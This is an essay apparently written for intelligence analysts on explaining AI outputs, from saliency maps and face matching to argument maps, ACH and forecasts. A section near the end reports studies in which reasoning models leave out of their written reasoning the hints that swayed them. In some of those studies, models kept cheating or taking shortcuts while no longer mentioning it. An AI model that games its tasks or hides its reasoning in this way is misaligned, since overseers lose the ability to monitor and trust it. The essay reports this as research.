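People often accepted early saliency methods because their maps looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that did not depend on whether the maps looked sensible. In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases.

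Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because they produced almost the same maps from a network with random weights. Some other methods changed numerically but still showed the outline of the bird in the test photograph, so a viewer might not have noticed that the network was useless. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which involves no trained model, and got very similar pictures. An analyst who sees a heat map trace the outline of a ship may therefore be seeing the edges in the photograph rather than what the model relied on.

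Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the model. Later researchers have tried to measure faithfulness more directly with deletion tests, which remove the most highlighted patches first and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen compared seven saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier and found that the results depended heavily on how they removed a patch. When they painted patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than 0.355 for random removal (lower is better). When they made the model ignore the patches instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random removal 0.512. They attribute the poor results with black patches to the blackening, which produced images unlike any the model had seen. A vendor who describes a map as faithful should therefore say which test it passed.

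*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when inputs are correlated, as they are when features usually appear together. Ships at a berth usually have cranes next to them, so of two equally accurate versions of a detector, one might rely mainly on the hull and the other mainly on the crane. A single ranking cannot be true of both versions unless it leaves hull and crane tied. After a software update, the analyst may see a different heat map for the same image even though the detector is right just as often.

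A faithful heat map may look wrong. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that if a classifier relies on an object's surroundings, its faithful maps will miss the object. If the heat map for the berth highlights the quay, the analyst should suspect the detector before the map, because the detector may have learned that busy quays usually have ships.

An analyst mostly wants to know whether a map can reveal that a flag is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the edges of the X-ray. They calculated how often a correct flag would have a more concentrated map than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The maps scored between 0.48 and 0.62. The classifiers' confidence, measured as the distance from the cut-off, scored higher, between 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the maps to a confidence-based check never improved it by more than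 0.011.

In Hanoi, the maps made the check worse for one of the classifiers. More concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the training hospital was wrong in Hanoi. Keeping the more confident half of that classifier's flags in Hanoi would have cut the share of wrong flags from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would have cut it only to 50%.

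This is partly because, for that classifier, the values in the full map add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore shows where the evidence for the score lies, but adds no new evidence that the score is right. A confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that looks like disease, and the map highlights it as it would a real case. Chapagai and colleagues tested only one property of the maps and did not ask radiologists to use them, so a skilled reader might still notice things their measure missed.

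### What doctors did with image explanations

In a 2022 online experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that appeared to come from an AI system. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice, which was correct for six cases and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the relevant parts of the X-ray, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

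When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw a typical example. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also took less time to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none. Radiologists drew the boxes, so the boxes were probably more accurate than a real system's would be. On a set of Stanford X-rays, the peak of Chapagai and colleagues' better-placed heat maps fell on the abnormality 57.5% of the time, while radiologists marked it correctly 88.8% of the time.

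Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, compared clinicians who saw explanations with a group who did not. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Each then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heat maps as explanations.

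| Model shown | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss from the biased models (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect. One of these models predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, heat maps pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to see that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A warning that the model tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients would have saved most of that work, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

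Other evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding saliency maps raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant gain. In another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and reduced it in two.

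Whether an explanation helps also depends on the kind of error. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used explanations of software that judged how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and catch mistakes there, but did not help them assess how the software had classified the whole case.

### Matching faces

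A heat map is harder to use for a face match than for a ship detection. The analyst can see whether a highlighted shape is a hull, but a map that highlights the eyes does not show how they were similar. *Found in Translation* (2025) describes software that makes such maps by covering one part of a face at a time. For one pair of photographs with a score of 0.94, the map marked the eyes as different and the rest of the face as similar. According to the paper, changing one patch can alter how a model processes the whole face, so the effect of covering the eyes may not be due to the eyes alone.

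People and algorithms also judge similarity somewhat differently. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that human and algorithmic similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.54 for photographs of the same person and 0.43 for different people. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm's scores helped participants, who knew that the system was extremely accurate, but they still made mistakes that they could have avoided by always following the scores.

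More often, researchers have worried that people follow the software too readily. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Labels giving an earlier decision about each pair swayed the ratings, and it made no difference whether volunteers thought the label came from a person or a computer. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an older experiment with labels that were right in 60% of trials, wrong in 20% and "unresolved" in the rest. Participants tended to follow the labels even after being told to ignore them. In the paper's own experiment, people relied more on automation when they had less time.

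Having analysts record their own judgement before they see the software's may be a good remedy. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* cites research in which combining the ratings of one trained facial examiner and one algorithm produced perfect accuracy. Such a combination is less useful if the examiner has already seen the algorithm's answer. Adding information to the screen is a less certain remedy. Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *PADTHAI-MM* that displays based on intelligence tradecraft standards, which researchers have tried on face matching, can raise trust without improving results.

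The base-rate problem arises again when software searches a large database. If the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers and compares a face with a million photographs, it will return about ten strangers even if the right person is not in the database. The explanation of a match should therefore include the size of the database and the next-best candidates. If the second candidate scores almost as high as the first, the analyst has good reason to be cautious about the match.

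### When a model describes an image in words

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and replies in text. Given an image of the berth, it might write that a cargo ship is unloading arms, and add that the hatches are open and there are long crates on the quay. The added sentence reads as an explanation and makes two new claims about the image, either of which could be wrong, so the analyst should treat it as a second output to check. Covering the crates in the image and running the model again would test whether they affected its answer.

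The way developers train models to write such descriptions is a further reason for caution. *VerLM* (2026), a system that explains face comparisons, learned from explanations that a language model wrote after receiving the correct answer for each pair of faces. A system trained this way learns to write a convincing case for an answer. One of the explanations lists almond-shaped eyes, a straight nose, high cheekbones, a strong jawline and a warm skin tone, which a great many people share.

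*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) reports such a case, in which models correctly described similarities between two faces that belonged to different people. An analyst who checked every item in the description would have found no mistake. The description also needed to include how common those features are. In another case, the written reasons helped show that a second face in one photograph and the angle of the head had probably misled the models.

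Even the best models make simple mistakes about what is in an image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four versions of a question correctly four times each for only 85.8% of the sets. About 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). In the port case, these would mean placing the ship at the wrong berth or reporting nine crates instead of ten.

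Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates don't carry over to satellite images. Their findings about possible remedies are more useful to an analyst:

- Longer reasoning did little for vision. Reducing one model's reasoning effort from high to low cost it 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 on visual ones.
- Asking again catches some errors. About half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and repetition would not expose those.
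- A second model may make the same mistake. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.
- Doubtful wording is a poor guide. Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of the failures examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not count hedges in correct answers, so they can't say whether a hedge signals an error.

A person looking at the image is often the better check. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the hardest tasks for the models but among the easiest for people, who typically took about a minute on a visual question. An analyst should therefore read the name on the ship's hull from the image whenever a conclusion depends on it.

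Doctors do not seem to check written explanations this way. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. Some had no AI help. Others saw output from GPT-4, a much older model than those in Kelly and colleagues' tests, in one of three formats: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

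Part of that gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant benefit. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with reasoning, about as often as when it came alone. With the list of five, they followed a wrong first choice between 63% and 80% of the time. Whether the explanation was correct had little effect on whether they followed the advice.

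Software can make a description easier to check by linking each phrase to a region of the original image. Clicking on "long crates" would zoom in on the quay. The analyst could see which phrases have nothing to link to, such as "arms" if the image shows only closed crates.

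## Explaining conclusions drawn from evidence

The agent in the port case concludes that the ship is delivering arms. An image can establish whether a ship is at the berth, but the claim about arms is an interpretation of many reports together. The explanation at the reasoning stage must therefore set out the argument in enough detail for the analyst to examine each part of it.

### What the explanation must contain

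| What to include | In the port case |
|---|---|
| The claim | The ship is unloading weapons at the closed berth, which is more specific than "the ship has links to arms smuggling" |
| The evidence for and against it | Two reports of weapons in the cargo, and a dockyard's note about a broken propeller |
| The reliability and independence of the sources | Whether both reports come from the same docker, and whether he could see the crates |
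| The assumptions | The port authority closed the berth because of this cargo |
| The rival hypotheses | The ship is delivering machine parts, or has come in for repairs |
| What would change the conclusion | A new propeller on the quay, or proof that the docker was elsewhere that night |

Assumptions are the hardest of these to find, because no citation marks where the argument relies on one. A system can cite a report that the berth is closed, then treat the closure as a sign of secrecy, although the port authority may just be repairing a crane.

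### Two reports or one source

Independence is easy to leave out, and leaving it out can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that before reading any reports, the analyst puts the odds of an arms delivery at 1 to 4, or 20%. Each of the two reports has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that such a report is three times as likely to appear if the ship is delivering arms as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by both ratios:

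odds = (1 ÷ 4) × 3 × 3 = 2.25

probability = 2.25 ÷ 3.25 ≈ 69%

If both reports repeat one docker's story, the second would have appeared whether or not the story was true. Its likelihood ratio is 1:

odds = (1 ÷ 4) × 3 × 1 = 0.75

probability = 0.75 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 43%

The same two reports make an arms delivery more likely than not in one case and less likely than not in the other. In general, the second report *E*₂ should count only for what it adds to the first, *E*₁:

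ratio for *E*₂ = P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, arms) ÷ P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, no arms)

Two dockers who have never met can still be dependent sources if both heard the same rumour, or if the port's security service told them the same lie.

The analyst often doesn't know whether the reports share a source. Imagine 1,000 ships like this one, of which 200 carry arms. A source reports arms for 60% of the ships that carry them and 20% of those that don't, which gives the ratio of 3. The two reports come from separate sources for half of the ships and from a single source for the other half. The table counts the ships with both reports.

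| | Ships with arms | Ships without arms | Share with arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| One shared source | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| All ships with two reports | 96 | 96 | 50% |

An analyst who thinks the two reports are as likely to share a source as not should therefore put the probability at 50%. This is below 56%, the midpoint between 43% and 69%, because matching reports are more common when both come from one source. Of the 192 ships with two reports, 140 have reports from a single source. An analyst who sees two reports agree therefore has reason to check where they came from.

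Counting repeated reports as independent causes a larger error when there are more citations. If all 12 of the agent's citations had a ratio of 3 and were independent, the probability of an arms delivery would be above 99.99%, but if they all repeated the docker's account, it would still be 43%. The list of citations could look the same in both cases, so the system has to trace each report to its origin and group those that share one.

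The same arithmetic can show what would change the conclusion. Suppose the dockyard's note is four times as likely to exist when the ship isn't delivering arms as when it is. Adding the note would lower the probability of an arms delivery from 69% to 36% if the two reports are independent, and from 43% to 16% if they are not.

### Argument maps

Few intelligence reports come with a likelihood ratio attached. An argument map shows how a conclusion depends on its evidence without requiring exact numbers. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore drew such charts for court cases in the early twentieth century. Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents*, describe software that builds them, including an assistant for intelligence analysts. It works in five steps:

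1. Put the hypothesis at the top, such as "the ship is delivering arms".
2. Add the arguments for it on one side and the arguments against it on the other.
3. Break each argument into simpler claims. For example, the ship must have taken arms on board, and the crew must be unloading them here.
4. Attach evidence to the simplest claims, and judge how credible each item is and how relevant it is to the claim. The force of an item is the lower of these two ratings.
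5. Work back up. An argument that needs several claims to be true is only as strong as its weakest claim. At each level, weigh the strongest support against the opposing evidence.

Under the rule in step 4, a report has little force if it is reliable but has little bearing on the cargo, or if it is damning but comes from a known liar. A human source's credibility depends on competence, truthfulness and accuracy. The docker may be honest but unable to tell a crate of rifles from a crate of pump parts. Tecuci and colleagues rate truthfulness alone as weak grounds for believing a report.

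Because the software uses only the strongest support, a second report of the same strength adds nothing. This is right if both reports come from the docker, but too cautious if they are independent. The software counts corroboration separately, as a reason to believe the source. But an analyst who enters the docker's second account as corroboration of his first is again counting the same source twice.

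A map also shows which questions nobody has answered. Tecuci and colleagues argue that an assessment should give both the probability of a hypothesis and how much confidence to place in that probability, given the questions still open. A 69% probability based on two reports deserves less confidence than the same probability after someone has checked the ship's last port, its insurance and the dockyard.

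Another kind of map shows only which arguments attack which others. For example, "the docker is paid for each report" attacks "the docker says there are weapons", and "a photograph shows the same crates" might counter that attack. A set of arguments is acceptable if none of them attacks another and together they counter every attack from outside. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (edited by Castagna, Mumford and colleagues, 2022), Lars Bengel suggests explaining such a set as a sequence of small conflicts, each of which must be resolved before the next appears. An analyst could then follow a long dispute one objection at a time.

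### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) sets the rival explanations side by side. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised it because he thought that analysts tended to pick a likely answer, look for evidence that fitted it and stop. They could then miss the fact that the same evidence fitted other answers equally well. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, his account of the method from 1999, has eight steps:

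1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and any expected signs that are missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
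5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

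Step 3 measures diagnosticity, which is how well an item of evidence separates the hypotheses. Heuer compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. In the port case, the crates on the quay are weak evidence because they do little to separate the hypotheses.

| Evidence | Arms | Machine parts | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long crates on the quay | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
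| Berth closed to other ships | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| First report of weapons | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Second report of weapons | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Dockyard's note about a propeller | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| **Marks against** | **1** | **4** | **2** |

Arms comes out ahead. But if both reports come from the docker, they belong in a single row, and arms and repairs then tie with one mark each. Heuer warned that the count gives only a rough ranking and that the analyst must make the final decision.

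The matrix also leaves out the analyst's starting odds of 1 to 4. The National Academies record the objection that the method gives no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. Counting only the marks against a hypothesis also discards information, since strong support for arms counts no more than weak support. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, add that ACH has no definition of "consistent". Some analysts may take it to mean how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and others how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence.

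### How ACH has done in experiments

Heuer called ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but experiments have not supported this claim. In one, 50 UK intelligence analysts judged the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, and the exact percentage of people in each tribe for whom each fact was true. Half the analysts had just trained in ACH and had to use it.

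The researchers calculated the correct probabilities by treating the 12 facts as independent. The ACH group's estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without. ACH did help analysts recognise which facts were most useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the calculated usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. Yet the ACH users who recognised the useful facts best were no more accurate than the rest.

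Correcting the numbers afterwards helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% reduced the average error by 35%. Then averaging the adjusted probabilities across all 50 analysts reduced it by 61% in total. A computer can do both instantly, but only if several analysts have given probabilities for the same hypotheses.

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, also found that ACH failed to improve accuracy, and that it made people's probabilities less coherent. People using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent, and making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. A note saying that two port reports share a source may therefore not be enough. It would be safer for the software to merge them into one row that the analyst can open to see both.

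These tasks used precise statistics, which analysts seldom have. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates a more realistic task, with evidence in words such as "likely" and human sources graded for reliability. Using ACH again did not improve coherence. Participants who used it also gave weight to evidence that favoured neither hypothesis.

Relying only on supporting evidence, the habit Heuer wanted to correct, may be less common among analysts than he thought. In a study of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed the evidence on both sides without any training in ACH, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. The layout of the hypotheses may also matter. In an experiment with 161 students and staff at a British university, people were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the hypotheses were in rows than when they were in columns,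 the layout Heuer recommended.

Training in working with numbers has shown more promise. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) briefly taught 43 analysts to organise probability problems using trees of counts, much like the table of 1,000 ships. Their judgements became more coherent. After the training, they chose the hypothesis they rated more probable 83% of the time, up from 53%. The study had no untrained group, so practice may account for some of the gain.

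In all of these experiments, people used ACH to reach their own conclusions. For explanation, it matters more whether a matrix helps a reviewer find a mistake in someone else's conclusion. The port matrix does make some mistakes easy to spot, such as the duplicated row. An AI system could reasonably present its evidence in a matrix, as long as the analyst doesn't treat the marks at the bottom as a measure of probability.

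### Evidence for the analyst's own hypotheses

An AI system could fill in the whole matrix and report that arms is the most likely explanation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this is usually the wrong kind of help. Most explainable systems recommend an answer and then justify it, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". This gives people who disagree with the recommendation little help in judging whether their own idea is better.

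Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses a hypothesis and the system gives the evidence for and against it. The system may narrow the options to a few plausible hypotheses, but it doesn't have to recommend one. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The system rules out four and highlights the other three. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the system shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

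In the port case, the analyst could select "repairs" and see the dockyard's note on one side and the docker's story on the other. This idea existed before Miller named it. *Introspective Self-Explanations for Report Generation in Intelligence Analysis* mentions a system called AHEAD that used past cases to build evidence for and against a hypothesis about a new situation.

Miller bases the proposal partly on how good decision-makers work. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. An analyst who suspects arms should therefore be free to start from that suspicion, provided the system makes evidence against it as easy to find as evidence for it.

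He intends evaluative AI for decisions that have serious consequences and allow enough time to explore the options. It suits assessing the port better than sorting thousands of alerts. He also acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach probably demands more effort from them.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal with 302 members of the public, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system measured how much each feature *x* of a house, such as its age, counted for or against a hypothesis *h*:

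weight of evidence = log [P(*x* | *h*) ÷ P(*x* | not *h*)]

The weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the port example. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. The software can add the weights only if it assumes, as Le and colleagues did, that the features are independent. A system that made this assumption about the port reports would count the docker's evidence twice.

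The table shows the results for the three groups. The Brier score measures the error in people's stated probabilities, so lower is better.

| What people saw | Followed the model when it was wrong | Departed from the model when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence behind it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| The evidence behind the model's answer, with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
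| The evidence for and against all three price ranges | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

People judged probabilities best when they saw evidence on every hypothesis, and they took no longer, at about 18 minutes, but the gain was small. The model was wrong about half of the houses by design, so following it led to more errors than following a good system would. Misleading evidence still misled people. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and everyone in a follow-up study chose that price, but the actual price was high.

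*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less favourable result. Participants were given 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each one earned more than the median income. One group worked without AI. The others saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against, both, or two buttons that revealed the evidence. The version with buttons was closest to Miller's proposal, but it did not significantly improve the estimates, and participants made little use of the evidence.

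The contrast between the two experiments suggests that it matters whether people have to ask for contrary evidence. Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default and Kornowicz hid it, although the tasks also differed in other ways. For an analyst, the safer design is to show the strongest piece of evidence against the chosen hypothesis from the start. Neither experiment tested analysts or included sources that might be lying.

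### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

A language model can write an argument for any of the port hypotheses in a few seconds. Its written reasons, or rationale, may cite the docker, mention the dockyard's note and explain why the arms hypothesis is still more likely. But the model produced its answer through a huge number of calculations, which the rationale may not describe. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text can influence the answer, but it may leave out other things that influenced it.

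In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' rationales disclose what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful rationale would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful rationales tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed rationale may still be unfaithful.

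An analyst can easily give a hint without meaning to. If the analyst asks the agent to "find out what weapons this ship is carrying", the agent may settle on arms partly because of the wording, then justify the conclusion with the crates and the docker. A reader of the finished rationale could not tell that a neutral question might have led to "repairs".

Training can make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Google reported a similar result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), after its penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.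 The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A tidy rationale may therefore come from a model that has learned to leave certain things out. An intelligence service buying such a system should ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the written reasoning during training, because users can't tell this from the text.

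Analysts can test a rationale themselves. If the agent described the docker's reports as decisive, the analyst can remove them and run the agent again. If it still concludes "arms" with the same confidence, it probably did not depend on them in the way it described. The analyst can also reword the question or reorder the reports. Each version needs several runs, since the answer may vary by chance. These tests can expose an unfaithful rationale, but passing them doesn't prove that a rationale is complete, because the analyst can only test influences he or she has thought of.

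### Whether citations support the sentences

It is easier to check whether a rationale matches its sources. Researchers usually measure this with citation recall, the share of sentences that the cited passages fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that are relevant to the sentence they accompany. In their test of SmartBook, Gangi Reddy and colleagues measured a recall of 69% and a precision of 64.7%, so about a third of the citations were not relevant to their sentence.

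An experienced analyst then edited 94 of SmartBook's summaries to a professional standard. The analyst removed less than 2.5% of the content and spent most of the effort adding evidence. Many of the poorly supported sentences may have been true but lacked the right citation. Or the analyst may have missed some false ones, since a plausible sentence with a citation beside it is easy to accept.

SmartBook used models that are now several generations old, but newer systems still have the problem. *DeepTRACE*, a September 2025 audit of AI search and research tools, found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The research agents that Singha Roy and colleagues tested in 2026 also overstated what the documents they cited showed. These studies measured different things on different questions, so they can't show whether citations are improving.

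Even at 80% accuracy, an analyst should expect two or three of the agent's 12 citations to fail. Checking all 12 may take an hour. An analyst with less time should start with the items that would change the conclusion if they were wrong, as in step 6 of ACH. In the port case, these are the docker's reports and the dockyard's note. The analyst can check the evidence about the crates later, because it fits every hypothesis.

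An accurate citation can also mislead. "Two reports describe weapons in the cargo" is true, and both citations fully support it, even if the docker is the source for both reports. An automated checker that compares each sentence with its source would rate it as fully supported. Checking for shared sources requires knowing where the reports got their information, which their text may not reveal.

### What a checkable rationale is worth

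An analyst can use an agent's rationale without knowing whether it faithfully describes how the agent reached its conclusion, just as a court can accept a barrister's argument without knowing whether the barrister believes it. If the reports contain what the agent claims they do, the sources are reliable and independent, and the conclusion follows from the reports, the analyst has good grounds for the conclusion, however the agent reached it.

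*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes between methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and methods that help them understand the system and its reliability. When nobody knows whether a rationale is faithful to the agent's reasoning, it can serve only the first purpose. It gives the analyst no reason to think that the agent would have reached a different conclusion if the docker had retracted his story, or that it will reason in the same way about the next ship. To judge those things, the analyst needs the results of tests in which someone changed the evidence, and a record of how often the agent has been right.

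The analyst also cannot assume that the cited evidence is a fair selection. An agent with 4,000 reports to choose from can probably find a dozen that seem to support almost any reasonable claim, and its argument cannot include documents it never retrieved. The analyst can check this by asking for the best case for repairs in a separate run without access to the first answer. If that case is just as convincing, the 12 citations for arms are much weaker evidence than they seemed.

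An analyst can write "One docker, whose account appears in two reports, says the cargo includes weapons," and a reviewer can confirm it from the evidence. The analyst needs more than the system's rationale to write "The system concluded that the cargo was arms because of the docker's account," because that is a claim about how the model reached its conclusion.

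## Explaining forecasts

The analyst cannot yet check the third output in the port case, the 70% chance that the ship sails within 72 hours. The decision-maker has to act before the outcome is known, so the explanation has to rely on what the analyst can examine beforehand: the question the model answered, the evidence it used and how its earlier forecasts turned out.

### What should come with the 70%

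| What to include | In the port case |
|---|---|
| The exact event and deadline | The ship leaves the harbour, and not just the berth, by 06:00 on Thursday |
| The probability | 70% |
| The comparison class | Of 200 ships the model has followed at this port, 58 sailed within 72 hours |
| The factors driving the estimate | A food delivery raised it, and the dockyard's note about the propeller lowered it |
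| What would change it | Proof that the propeller is broken, or a storm that closes the harbour |
| The age of the data | The latest image is 20 hours old, and the model's training data end in March |
| The record on similar questions | Of 50 earlier forecasts near 70%, 28 came true |

Nobody can score a forecast later if its wording leaves room for argument. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, has to define each outcome precisely because money depends on it. Partly for this reason, Li, Li and Cong (2026) drew 3,000 questions from the site to test language models in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. An intelligence service has no bettors to object to loose wording, so someone has to write down in advance what counts as the forecast event, such as a ship sailing.

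The deadline matters because a forecast goes stale. Suppose the ship is equally likely to leave in any hour. A 70% chance of leaving within 72 hours is a 30% chance of staying that long, so the chance of staying through any 24 hours is

0.30^(24 ÷ 72) ≈ 67%

If the ship is still there after 48 hours, the chance that it leaves before the deadline has fallen to 33%. An analyst who copies the original 70% into a report on the third day overstates that chance by a factor of two, although the model made no mistake.

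The comparison class is the set of past cases that the forecast starts from. Here it gives a starting rate of 58 in 200, or 29%, and the system must explain the rise from there to 70%. Someone could reasonably choose another class, such as ships at closed berths or ships with damaged propellers, and get a very different rate from far fewer cases. The analyst therefore needs the number of cases as well as the percentage.

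Developers who calculate base rates carefully seem to do better. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports a survey of people who entered automated forecasters, or bots, in the platform's tournaments. Of the 15 highest-placed prize winners, 40% said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half. Better developers may also do many other things differently.

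### Chance and lack of knowledge

Two analysts can both be right to say 70% but need to take different next steps, because their uncertainty can have different sources. Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something. Van Gerwen and colleagues note that more information may reduce epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose first that the ship is in good order and that seven in ten ships like it leave within three days, depending on tides, paperwork and the crew's mood. The 70% is then mostly chance, and another satellite image would barely change it. Now suppose instead that everything depends on the propeller. If it works, the ship has a 90% chance of leaving, and if it is broken, 10%. The model puts the chance that it works at 75%:

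0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70%

In this case, one reliable answer from the dockyard would move the forecast to 90% or 10%. The AI system has to tell the analyst which situation applies, because the number is the same in both. It should also name the missing fact so that the analyst can ask for it before the deadline.

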